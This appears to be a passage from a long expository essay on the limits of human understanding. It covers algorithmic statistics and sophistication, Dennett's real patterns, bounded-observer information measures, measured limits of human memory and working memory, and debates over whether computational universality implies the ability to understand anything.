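A spectator who knows that a penalty taker picks left or right at random understands the tactic completely, even though they can't predict where the next shot will go. The argument from memory assumes that understanding a behaviour requires a complete description of it. If understanding requires only a description of the behaviour's regularities, the memory limit applies to far fewer behaviours.

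### Separating a pattern from its accidents

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity counts a string's structure and its randomness together. Kolmogorov suggested a way to separate them in talks in the 1970s. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs those talks from abstracts, recollections and a photograph of his blackboard. His method, now called a two-part code, describes a set of strings that share some property and then gives the string's position in a list of that set. For example, the four-bit strings with three 1s are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, so "three 1s in four bits, number 3" describes 1101.

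Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and someone records a million flips with exactly 700,000 heads. There are several ways to divide the description:

| Set of strings | Bits to describe the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million bits | under 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| All of those with 700,000 heads | under 1,000 | about 881,000 | about 882,000 |
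| This string alone | about 881,000 | 0 | about 881,000 |

The set of all million-bit strings does not capture the bias towards heads, so the total description is too long. The set that contains only this string gives a short total, but its description includes every accidental flip as part of the pattern. The set of million-bit strings with 700,000 heads gives nearly the shortest possible total, and the set itself takes very few bits to describe. Its description is the model part, which consists of the number of heads, taking 20 bits, and instructions for listing the strings.

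Kolmogorov's structure function shows how much a longer model would help. For a string x and a limit of k bits on the model, it is

H_k(x) = min{log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ k},

where |S| is the number of strings in the set S. In other words, it is the number of bits needed for the position in the smallest set that k bits can describe. For the biased coin, it starts at a million and falls to about 881,000 once k is large enough to include the number of heads. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only about one bit in the position, because nothing is left to do but copy the flips into the model. The length of the shortest model that gives a total close to K(x) is the string's sophistication. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who introduced this term in the 1980s, described it as the "minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute" to an unknown source broadcasting the string.

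The imaginary observer with a billion bits of memory could understand a much longer record of this coin. The shortest description of 10¹⁵ flips is nearly a million times longer than that memory can hold, but the number of heads takes only 50 bits to store. An observer who knows the bias can guess heads every time and be right 70 per cent of the time, and more memory could not improve that rate.

Scientists often understand a behaviour without being able to reproduce every detail of it. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* describes a record of planetary observations in which the laws of gravity and the values that go into them belong to the model, but the measurement errors do not. Astronomers who couldn't reproduce any of those errors would still understand how planets move.

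However, a short model doesn't always allow prediction. In the earlier example of a block of 10¹² random bits that repeats for ever, the model part specifies only that a block of this length repeats. The block itself, which an observer needs to predict the next symbol, belongs to the accidental part.

### Strings with a model part too large to remember

For any finite memory, some strings have a model part too long to fit in it. Vitányi proves that for every length n, some n-bit string has a sophistication of at least n − log₂n − 2 log₂log₂n, apart from a constant. For a trillion bits, this bound is only about 50 bits below the full length. Almost everything in such a string is regularity, and its simplest explanation is the string itself.

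A proof in Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, shows where strings of this kind come from. Applied to the imaginary observer, it goes as follows:

1. Take every set that has a description of at most 3 billion bits and contains at most 2 to the power 6 billion strings.
2. There are fewer than 2 to the power 3 billion and one such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2 to the power 9 billion and one strings.
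3. There are 2 to the power 10 billion strings of 10 billion bits, so most of them are in none of these sets. Pick the first one in alphabetical order.

This string can be described in about 3 billion bits by specifying which program of up to that length runs longest before stopping. Running all the others for the same time is enough to find every set, and then the first string outside them. But with any model of up to 3 billion bits, specifying the string's position takes more than 6 billion bits, so the two-part description is at least twice as long as necessary. A good model therefore needs about 3 billion bits, three times the observer's memory.

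Nobody is likely to meet such a string. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a program with access to coin flips has a chance of at most about 2^(−α) of printing a string with no good model of α bits or less. The exact bound includes a factor that grows as a fixed power of the string's length, but this matters little when α is large. The bound also weakens as the program gets longer, so it is of little use for a mind with an enormous program if we consider the mind on its own. But if simple physical laws and chance produced that mind, we can treat the whole process as a short program, and the bound applies again.

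Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, goes further and argues that such strings don't occur in nature. They contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, a question no program can answer in general. Epstein relies on a postulate by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that nobody can find much such information in the physical world.

This appears to answer the argument from memory, but it also shows a weakness in sophistication as a measure of understanding. Epstein proves that every ordinary string has a short model, but the model in the proof is a section of a list of everything printed by programs up to a certain length. Knowing which section a string belongs to wouldn't help anyone understand it. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial restrictions on which models to allow.

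Vitányi points out that if a universal machine counts as a model, the same short model, "run the following program", fits every string, and all the information moves into the accidental part. He therefore allows only models that are certain to finish on every input, but he sets no limit on how long they take. Yudkowsky's simulated civilisation has a 400-bit description, so its sophistication can't be much more than 400 bits. To help a real observer, a model has to be short enough to remember and quick enough to use.

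### Dennett's patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) connects compression with understanding in a way that allows for observers of different abilities. He holds that data contain a pattern if they have a description shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. The description doesn't have to be perfect, since an observer can list the exceptions separately.

Suppose a record of a million dots consists of alternating black and white stripes, but a random tenth of the dots have the wrong colour. An observer who notices the stripes can describe the record in about 469,000 bits, nearly all of them for the errors. If the errors instead followed a complicated rule, an observer with more memory might learn it and shorten the description further. Both observers would have found a real pattern, but the stripes are easier to remember and give the right colour for nine dots in ten, so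 an observer may reasonably prefer them.

Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To work out a grid of a million cells 400 steps ahead, an observer who considers only cells must make 400 million updates. Someone who has noticed a glider can predict at once that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, unless it hits something.

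Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in human behaviour. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict people from physics alone, without attributing any thoughts to them. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, the example answers an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The intentional stance*, the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they miss something real, because they don't see that he could have dialled and spoken in countless other ways, or that someone else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

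*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* quotes another scene, in which a Martian and a human compete to predict what happens after a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. Her husband is on his way home with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine. The human hears her side of the conversation and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an immense number of physical events, and can't see how the human did it with so little information.

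Critics object that this account makes having a belief depend on who is watching, since people have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martians. Dennett replies that the pattern is there whether or not the Martians notice it. Either way, the example weakens the link between memory and understanding, because the Martians fail to understand the telephone call despite having the complete physical description, and the human understands it from a tiny part of that description. If alien behaviour has patterns at a similar level, we might find them without being able to follow the details.

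### Predicting the result without the moves

One such pattern is the pursuit of a goal. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do: from its physics, from its program, and from the assumption that it will choose good moves. The last method requires no information about how the computer works.

A person can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict their opponent's moves. A player who could always foresee a grandmaster's next move would be at least as good as the grandmaster, because they could make the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't know the moves in advance, but can confidently expect to lose. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below their opponent should expect to score about one point in eleven games.

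In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he knows that they will reach the airport. Similarly, he argues that believing a chess champion is intelligent lets us predict that the game will end in some position where the champion has won, even if we can't predict the champion's moves. A player who moved at random might be just as hard to predict from move to move, but would lose.

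The result of a game contains much less information than the moves. If a player makes 40 moves and has about 30 legal options each time, specifying the moves takes about 196 bits. Specifying whether the player wins, draws or loses takes at most 1.6 bits. An observer can foresee the result because many different sequences of moves lead to it, just as many different finger movements place the same order for shares.

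This method requires the observer to know what the agent wants and what it can affect. The rules of chess specify both, but an observer might not be able to work out either from an alien's behaviour. The observer can try to infer the goal from the record, but every record fits the goal of producing exactly that record. The two-part code helps rule out such goals, because a goal that takes as long to describe as the behaviour does not shorten the description. A good hypothesis is a simple goal that explains a lot of varied behaviour and continues to do so as the record grows.

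Knowing the goal isn't always enough either. If an agent has equally strong opponents, the observer can't tell who will win. If the agent can act in ways the observer has never heard of, the observer may correctly predict that it will succeed without foreseeing how, or what else it will change. Chess players don't face this problem because nothing outside the board counts. The observer also can't use this method if the agent hides its goals or pursues one with no effects the observer can see.

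### Predicting from a short stretch of the past

An observer who doesn't know of any goal may still predict well from recent events. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) measure a predictor's error as the average number of extra bits it needs to encode the next symbol, compared with a perfect predictor that has seen the whole past. They prove that the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an error of at most I/ℓ. Here I is the mutual information between past and future, which is the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. If past and future share 20 bits, for example, the last 200 symbols are enough to come within a tenth of a bit of the perfect predictor.

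If the short-sighted predictor does badly because it is missing information about the distant past, the next symbol reveals some of that information. The past contains only I bits of information about the future, so these errors can't continue for long. The theorem holds however far back the connections reach.

Sharan and colleagues apply this to hidden Markov models, machines that move randomly between hidden states and emit symbols depending on the state. If the machine has n states, its past and future output share at most log₂n bits of information, or at most 20 bits for a million states. A predictor can simply look up what followed the same recent symbols before. To complete the phrase "defer the details to the", it would check which word had usually come next.

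But the "short memory" in the title covers only recent symbols. The predictor also needs a table of what tends to follow each possible stretch of symbols, and this table can be enormous. For the repeating block of 10¹² random bits, the last 100 symbols almost certainly identify the current position, but the table needs about 10¹² entries. The data needed to learn such a table can also grow exponentially with ℓ. Sharan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can avoid this in general, assuming that certain logical problems are hard.

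They also warn that average error can be misleading. No short passage of a story contains its main message, yet a predictor that looks at only a few words at a time may score well by guessing common words. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film written by a neural network, in which most sentences make sense but the story has no overall plot.

### Structure that a limited observer can use

Sophistication allows unlimited time, so researchers have looked for measures that take the observer's abilities into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of the prediction methods an observer can use. Let H_V(Y) be the average number of bits by which the best of these methods is surprised by an outcome Y, and H_V(Y|X) the same average when the method also has some data X. The usable information that X gives about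 Y is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose an intercepted message says either "attack" or "wait", and both are equally likely. Without the message, an observer needs one bit to learn the plan. If the message is in plain language, reading it removes all the uncertainty, so it contains one bit of usable information. If it is well encrypted, it contains practically no usable information for an observer who can't break the code. If the observer could use every possible method, usable information would equal Shannon's mutual information, which is one bit in both cases if the ciphertext determines the plan.

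This leads to Xu and colleagues' main departure from Shannon's theory, in which processing data can never increase the information it contains about something else. Processing can increase usable information, as when decrypting the message raises it from zero bits to one. Similarly, a new method of analysis can make an old record informative without changing it.

Usable information concerns how well an observer can predict, not how much they have to learn in order to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the second quantity by putting a time limit on the two-part code. For a source X that produces strings, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a string, and generate strings with those probabilities, within T steps. They choose the program that minimises

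|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify a string once one has the program. The length of the chosen program is the source's epiplexity, and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the model part for an observer with limited time.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, or learnable structure, for efficient observers. The generator follows a rule, but these observers cannot learn it. If it turns a random seed into a million bits, the time-bounded entropy of those bits is close to a million bits, as it would be for coin flips.

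Limiting an observer's time can also make the model part longer. With unlimited time, an observer needs only Conway's rules and the starting grid to predict the Game of Life, but one who can't carry out all the steps has to learn about gliders and other recurring objects, including what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues argue that such an observer can learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains. They make the same point about AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games from only their rules, because its short rules and training method produced a large network.

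The argument from memory is stronger in this form. To predict Yudkowsky's civilisation without running its 400-bit program, an observer might have to learn its languages, institutions and technologies, and a good model of these could be too large for a human memory. Nobody has proved that this happens for any actual civilisation. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length. This minimum grows slowly, since increasing the length from a million to 10¹⁵ multiplies its logarithm by only two and a half.

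For real data, they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method adds up how far a network's prediction error is above its final level throughout training. They report that a typical dataset's epiplexity is much smaller than its random content, though epiplexity tends to grow with the dataset. Most of the bits in such a dataset are therefore details that an observer doesn't need to remember, but a larger dataset may reveal structure that a smaller one doesn't.

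None of these measures reflects how hard it is to find a good model. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague proposed a measure of this difficulty called K-incomprehensibility. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they describe it as the formal counterpart of "hard-to-learn good explanations" and distinguish it from the amount of information in a string and the time needed to compute the string. The digits of pi, for example, are easy to describe and compute, but someone who had never heard of pi might study them for a lifetime without finding the rule.

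Yampolskiy instead proposes measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand or develop it. He predicts that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond human understanding, because nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score compares people and has no fixed relation to the difficulty of a concept, so we can't use the figure to determine where human understanding ends.

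## Measured limits of human memory and pattern detection

Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured memory, learning and attention in bits and numbers of items, which fit the question better than IQ scores do. A person may retain a billion bits or more over a lifetime, but takes in only tens of bits a second and can keep about four things in mind at once.

### How much people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information an adult has learned from experience and still retains. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took tests, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, where even a vague memory helps. Other people took the same tests without having seen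 or heard the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group remembered. By Shannon's measure, someone who gets 90 per cent of true-or-false questions right, when others can only guess, has retained about half a bit per question.

Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that rate adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Still, a billion bits is a fairly realistic memory size for the imaginary observer.

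Estimates based on the brain's structure are far higher. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by five bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, half a million times Landauer's figure.

They base the five bits on *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), an electron microscope study of rat brain tissue. In some places, one neuron had formed two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had the same history of activity, so a difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely experience sets a synapse's strength. Greater precision makes more strengths distinguishable, and 32 distinguishable strengths would store five bits. *Information encoded in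 volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits, but this reduces the total by less than a factor of three.

The gap exists mainly because Landauer measured what people could show they had learned, whereas the synapse count is the number of bits needed to record the strength of every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that an ideal observer with direct access to the synapses could read out that many bits. A brain, however, has to retrieve its memories reliably through the firing of neurons. Zheng and Meister call their own figure a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. Landauer suggested that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store them.

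### How fast people take information in

Zheng and Meister get a much lower figure for storage from how quickly information can enter the brain. They compare many activities by how many possibilities a person distinguishes in a given time. For example, an expert typist copies about ten characters a second. English text contains only about one bit per character, because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess, so the typist handles about ten bits a second. If the characters are random, typists slow down sharply.

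Competitive memorisers do little better. A deck of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, and one champion memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. Zheng and Meister list these rates among others:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

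One estimate is that humans process information at about 10 bits a second, while their senses collect about a billion. At 10 bits a second, a person who learned day and night for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is less than four gigabytes. Even if every letter of the human genome shaped the brain independently, inheritance would add only about 6 × 10⁹ bits.

Such rates depend on what the person can already predict. Speakers of 17 languages transmit about 39 bits a second by one measure, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at only 13. The paper uses an AI language model to estimate how surprising each word is in context, and a listener who has followed the conversation is less surprised by a word than one who hears it alone.

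The rates also cover only part of what a brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they count only distinctions that affect the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say accounts for most of the information a person processes.

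Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. In their example, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Because this is a single simple statistic, it is weak evidence about what a violinist learns in twenty years of practice. The dispute matters less for explaining an alien's behaviour, since working out an explanation and putting it into words is deliberate thought, which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski agree is slow.

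### How many things a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that young adults can repeat back about seven items, whether they are binary digits, decimal digits or words. Seven binary digits contain seven bits, seven decimal digits about 23, and seven words about 70 if each is chosen from a list of a thousand. The limit is therefore on the number of familiar units, which Miller called chunks, rather than the number of bits.

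Someone who can convert each group of three binary digits into a digit from 0 to 7 can remember 110100111001 as 6471. This reduces twelve items to four, and reversing the rule recovers all twelve.

Miller's seven was only a rough estimate. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that the true limit is three to five chunks. People can often exceed this limit in everyday tasks by rehearsing items or combining them.

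Graeme Halford and colleagues devised a task in which combining items is difficult. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. The effect of freshness then depends on flavour, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If that difference between flavours is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. Describing a four-way or five-way interaction requires more conditions of this kind.

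In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues showed bar charts of invented results to 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data, and asked them to choose the wording that correctly described each chart. Speed and accuracy fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford told the University of Queensland (2005) that all these levels of complexity are logically possible but apparently "not cognitively manageable".

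A chart of a five-way interaction between variables with two values each has only 32 bars. Even at ten bits per bar, it contains 320 bits, which is negligible compared with a billion. The participants had to interpret the chart, not recall it, so their difficulty was in relating the variables to one another.

With a pencil, participants could have calculated the size of the interaction by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting those differences in pairs, and so on until one number remained. This takes 31 subtractions. However, someone who got the right number this way might still not know what it meant for cakes. Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard to break into parts. Many systems have parts that people can study separately, so the result doesn't show that people fail with every system of five variables.

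### Chess masters and the size of a chunk

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master could put back far more pieces than a beginner. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters do better because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and not because they have a larger working memory. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) notes their finding that the size of a chunk varies with expertise.

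Later experiments by Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet corrected this account. Strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces occur by chance. Masters' chunks are also larger than Chase and Simon had estimated.

Suppose a chess master knows 65,536 chunks, each a group of pieces in their usual places. Since this is 2¹⁶, specifying one chunk takes 16 bits. If four chunks cover a position with 24 pieces, the master can describe it in 64 bits and has only four items to remember. A beginner who remembers each piece separately has 24 items, and their squares alone take 144 bits.

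Like the library in the counting argument, the master's knowledge shortens only some descriptions. It helps with boards that resemble familiar positions, but hardly at all with random ones.

The limit of about four chunks therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of complexity. An alien's behaviour might seem too complicated for a newcomer to follow but involve only three or four familiar units for someone who had studied it for ten years. The student still has to learn those units at the slow rates that Zheng and Meister describe.

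### Longer rules are harder to learn

In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether the length of a concept's description determines how hard the concept is for people to learn. Sigman (2004), in *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics*, explains the idea with eight objects. Each is a circle or a triangle, red or yellow, and big or small. A category is any selection of these objects, and its complexity is the length of the shortest logical rule that picks out exactly the objects in it.

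Two categories of the same size can have very different complexities. The category "all the circles" contains four objects, and its rule uses one feature. Another category of four consists of the big yellow circle, the big red triangle, the small yellow triangle and the small red circle. The shortest rule for it is something like "big and either a yellow circle or a red triangle, or small and either a yellow triangle or a red circle", which uses features ten times. A person who memorised lists of objects would find the two categories equally hard.

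Feldman showed people all the members and non-members of a category and tested whether they could learn it. He used every possible category of a given size in several sets of objects. According to Sigman, the length of a category's shortest rule was the critical factor in how hard it was to learn. People also reduced categories to their simplest form without being told to.

This result supports the premise that longer descriptions are harder to understand, but it concerns rules of a few words. Difficulty starts to increase long before a rule approaches the capacity of long-term memory. Feldman's rules also use only logical combinations of visible features, so their length is not K, which allows descriptions by any program.

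People are sensitive to information even when they aren't trying to learn a rule. In experiments reported in *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), each stimulus stood for a point in a network, and a random walk through the network set the order of the stimuli. Reaction times increased by 32 milliseconds for every extra bit of information in a transition. But people reacted faster to some transitions than to others with the same amount of information, so their expectations didn't simply match the true probabilities.

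### Recognising and producing randomness

People notice only a small and uneven selection of the patterns that exist. In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira review experiments in which people judged truly random sequences to be non-random because the runs of identical symbols seemed too long. A series of 120 fair coin flips contains, on average, nearly two runs of six or more identical results. When people try to produce random sequences, they usually switch between heads and tails too often.

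Romano and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error: the first 40 binary digits of pi after the point look random to nearly everyone. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor model of the patterns people see, because it counts every pattern that any program could exploit.

They replaced it with a tiny programming language that has only two instructions, one to print a bit and one to repeat something a given number of times. Each print instruction adds 1 to a program's size, and repeating something n times adds log₁₀ n. Written out in full, 1001001001 has a size of 10. The program "print 1, then three times print two 0s and a 1" reduces this to 3.8. A computer can quickly calculate the smallest size for any string, whereas K is not computable.

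Thirty-eight volunteers then tried to produce random sequences by pressing a left or right arrow key, in four blocks of 120 presses. All of them had programming experience and knew the theory of randomness. They avoided the usual mistake of switching too often, changing keys 51 per cent of the time, but their sequences were still too regular. The average size was 48.4, compared with 53.0 for a standard random-number program and 53.9 for atmospheric noise. The sequences also became slightly simpler towards the end of a block, which Romano and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

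A program that chose whichever continuation had the shortest description predicted about 56 per cent of the volunteers' key presses, but only about half of the bits from the other two sources. Adjusting the description language to each person raised this to 58 per cent, which suggests that people have their own habits. The evidence for these habits is less secure because Romano and colleagues adjusted the program on the first 80 presses of each block and tested it on the last 80, so 40 presses were in both sets. However, the same adjustment did not significantly improve predictions of the random-number program's output.

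Peng, Genewein and Braun (2014), in *Assessing randomness and complexity in human motion trajectories*, found similar habits in people's movements. Ten people moved a cursor around a grid, and a program used up to eight previous moves to predict the next. When people tried to move at random, the program predicted their moves significantly better than those of an artificial random walk.

The participants then played a game in which they had to avoid a pursuer that predicted their moves. Feedback made them less predictable, but still less random than the artificial walk. People who are trying to move randomly therefore leave patterns that a simple program can find, though an alien might hide them better.

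### Which limit comes first

The argument from memory compares the length of a description with the brain's total storage, but a person would run out of time to read a long description before they ran out of room to store it. The following times assume that the person never stops to sleep:

| Length of description | At 10 bits a second | At 45 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ bits | 28 hours | 6 hours |
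| 10⁹ bits | 3 years | 8 months |
| 10¹² bits | 3,200 years | 700 years |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.6 million years | 350,000 years |

A description of 10¹² bits is also far longer than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a book has half a million characters and each carries one bit of information, the description would fill two million books. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* estimates that someone who reads two books a week from age 8 to 78 will finish 7,280. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000.

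Landauer's estimate of a billion bits also mainly reflects a limit on learning. As Merkle describes the calculation, Landauer multiplied a rate of learning by a lifetime and did not find people whose memories were full. If people lived for a thousand years, they might remember much more. An argument based on the brain's total capacity therefore starts from the wrong limit.

Correcting this lowers the limit on what a person can understand, since nobody can learn a description of 10¹² bits in a lifetime, even if their synapses have room for it. The argument from memory is no weaker if it uses the amount a person can take in before they die instead of the amount they can store.

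For most behaviour, though, working memory will cause trouble much earlier. Halford's participants failed on a chart that a person could read in under a minute, and Feldman's hardest categories have rules that fit in one sentence. In both cases the person can easily store the information but struggles to use all of it at once. Training can help by turning many items into one chunk, if the behaviour contains recurring groups. A rule in which everything depends on everything else would be hard even if it were short.

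These limits affect detection less than explanation. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can transmit up to 100 megabits a second, and the visual system processes different parts of an image in parallel. A viewer could notice broad stripes almost immediately in a million-bit record drawn as rows of black and white dots, although reading the dots aloud at one a second would take more than eleven days. But people can see only certain kinds of pattern, and the binary digits of pi drawn this way would look like static.

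## Whether the ability to run any computation is the ability to understand it

The limits psychologists have measured apply to a person working without aids. Egan and Deutsch accept those limits but think that paper and computers can make up for them, since anyone who can follow rules can run any program. This answers the argument from memory only if running a program is a way of understanding it.

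### The case for universality

In the *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan compares minds to two of his own computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. The Amiga could do any calculation the iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Each disk held 880 kilobytes, so matching the memory of an iMac with two gigabytes would take about 2,400 of them. The only exception he makes is responding to outside events in real time. He suspects that "something broadly similar" is true of minds, in that other beings may think faster or have more facts to hand, but every being that has mastered abstract reasoning uses the same general-purpose tools.

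In Egan's example the aliens are telling us things, so we have teachers, and the notebook could be for studying what they say. He doesn't claim that a person would have to simulate an alien's brain, and he presents the comparison with computers as a suspicion, not a proof.

Deutsch's argument is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Rees makes a similar comparison to a monkey and Darwinism in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*. He adds that we may first reach the limit when we try to understand very complex systems, such as our own brains.

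Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that automation couldn't supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

The second half of this dilemma is the weaker one. A fact could have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and others can't. Quantum theory, for example, is beyond chimpanzees but isn't supernatural. Deutsch's better, methodological argument is that people who accept explanations only superhumans can follow could defend any belief this way, including the Greek myths. That is a good reason not to assume a barrier without evidence, but it doesn't show that no barrier exists.

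Deutsch also distinguishes a universal computer, which can run any program, from a universal explainer, which can explain anything that has an explanation. He thinks humans are both. He allows that there could be levels of universality between the two, and only tentatively assumes that there are none.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson makes the computational part of the case, arguing that every machine above a certain threshold can simulate every other. Turing machines can do far more than finite-state machines, but this means no machine surpasses Turing machines by as much. He therefore finds it hard to believe that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, rather than just faster than us.

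### What the Church-Turing thesis contributes

If the notebook is for simulating the alien, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A Turing machine could do everything that an alien mind does when it understands something.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any Turing machine.
3. A person who carries out the steps by which a mind understands something will understand it too.
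4. Therefore, a person with enough paper and time can understand whatever the alien understands.

The second premise is the converse of the Church-Turing thesis, which is not itself one of the premises. The thesis says that a machine can calculate whatever a clerk can. Its converse is true and much easier to establish, because each step of a Turing machine is simple enough for a clerk to do by hand.

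The first premise is a claim about nature, and it goes further than a thesis about what a clerk can compute. Wolpert takes seriously the possibility that it is false, and describes an endless series of machines with ever stronger oracles, each able to solve problems that no machine below it could solve, however long it ran. If an alien had such an oracle, we couldn't keep up with it, no matter how much paper we had. But nobody has found a physical process that works as an oracle, so this is only a possibility.

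Only the third premise is in dispute. The theorems about universal machines guarantee that a person who runs a program correctly will get its output, but not that they will understand it. Egan can avoid this premise by having the person study the aliens' explanations instead of simulating their brains. But then he has to assume that tools that let a person calculate anything also let them understand anything, and no theorem supports that either.

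### Computations that nobody has time to finish

Suppose that simulating one second of an alien's thought takes 10¹⁵ steps, about ten for every synapse in a human brain. A person doing one step a second would need 32 million years. If the alien thought for ten minutes before answering a question, the person would need 19 billion years to work out the answer, longer than the universe has existed.

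Aaronson discusses a more extreme example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the proof is written in bits, a computer can check all 2ⁿ possible strings. The method is easy to understand, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Even at a billion billion strings a second, the search would take more than 10²⁷⁵ years.

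Egan could reply that physical limits apply to aliens too. If there is no faster way to search for the proof, the aliens don't know the answer either. If they have a faster method, they could teach it to us. And if they happened to find a proof, we could check it line by line, because a short proof is easy to check no matter how long it took to find.

The objection from time therefore applies mainly to computations that the aliens can finish and we can't. The number of these depends on our equipment as well as our minds. The ten minutes of alien thought would take a person 19 billion years to work through, but a computer that did 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish it in ten minutes.

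The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes can't be shortened by any method, and calls them computationally irreducible. One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of cells containing a single 1 among 0s. Each cell's value in the next row depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is 0, the new value is 1 when the cell or its right neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the left neighbour is 1, these results are reversed.

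The first five rows, without the surrounding 0s, are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram found no way to work out a distant entry without computing the rows before it.

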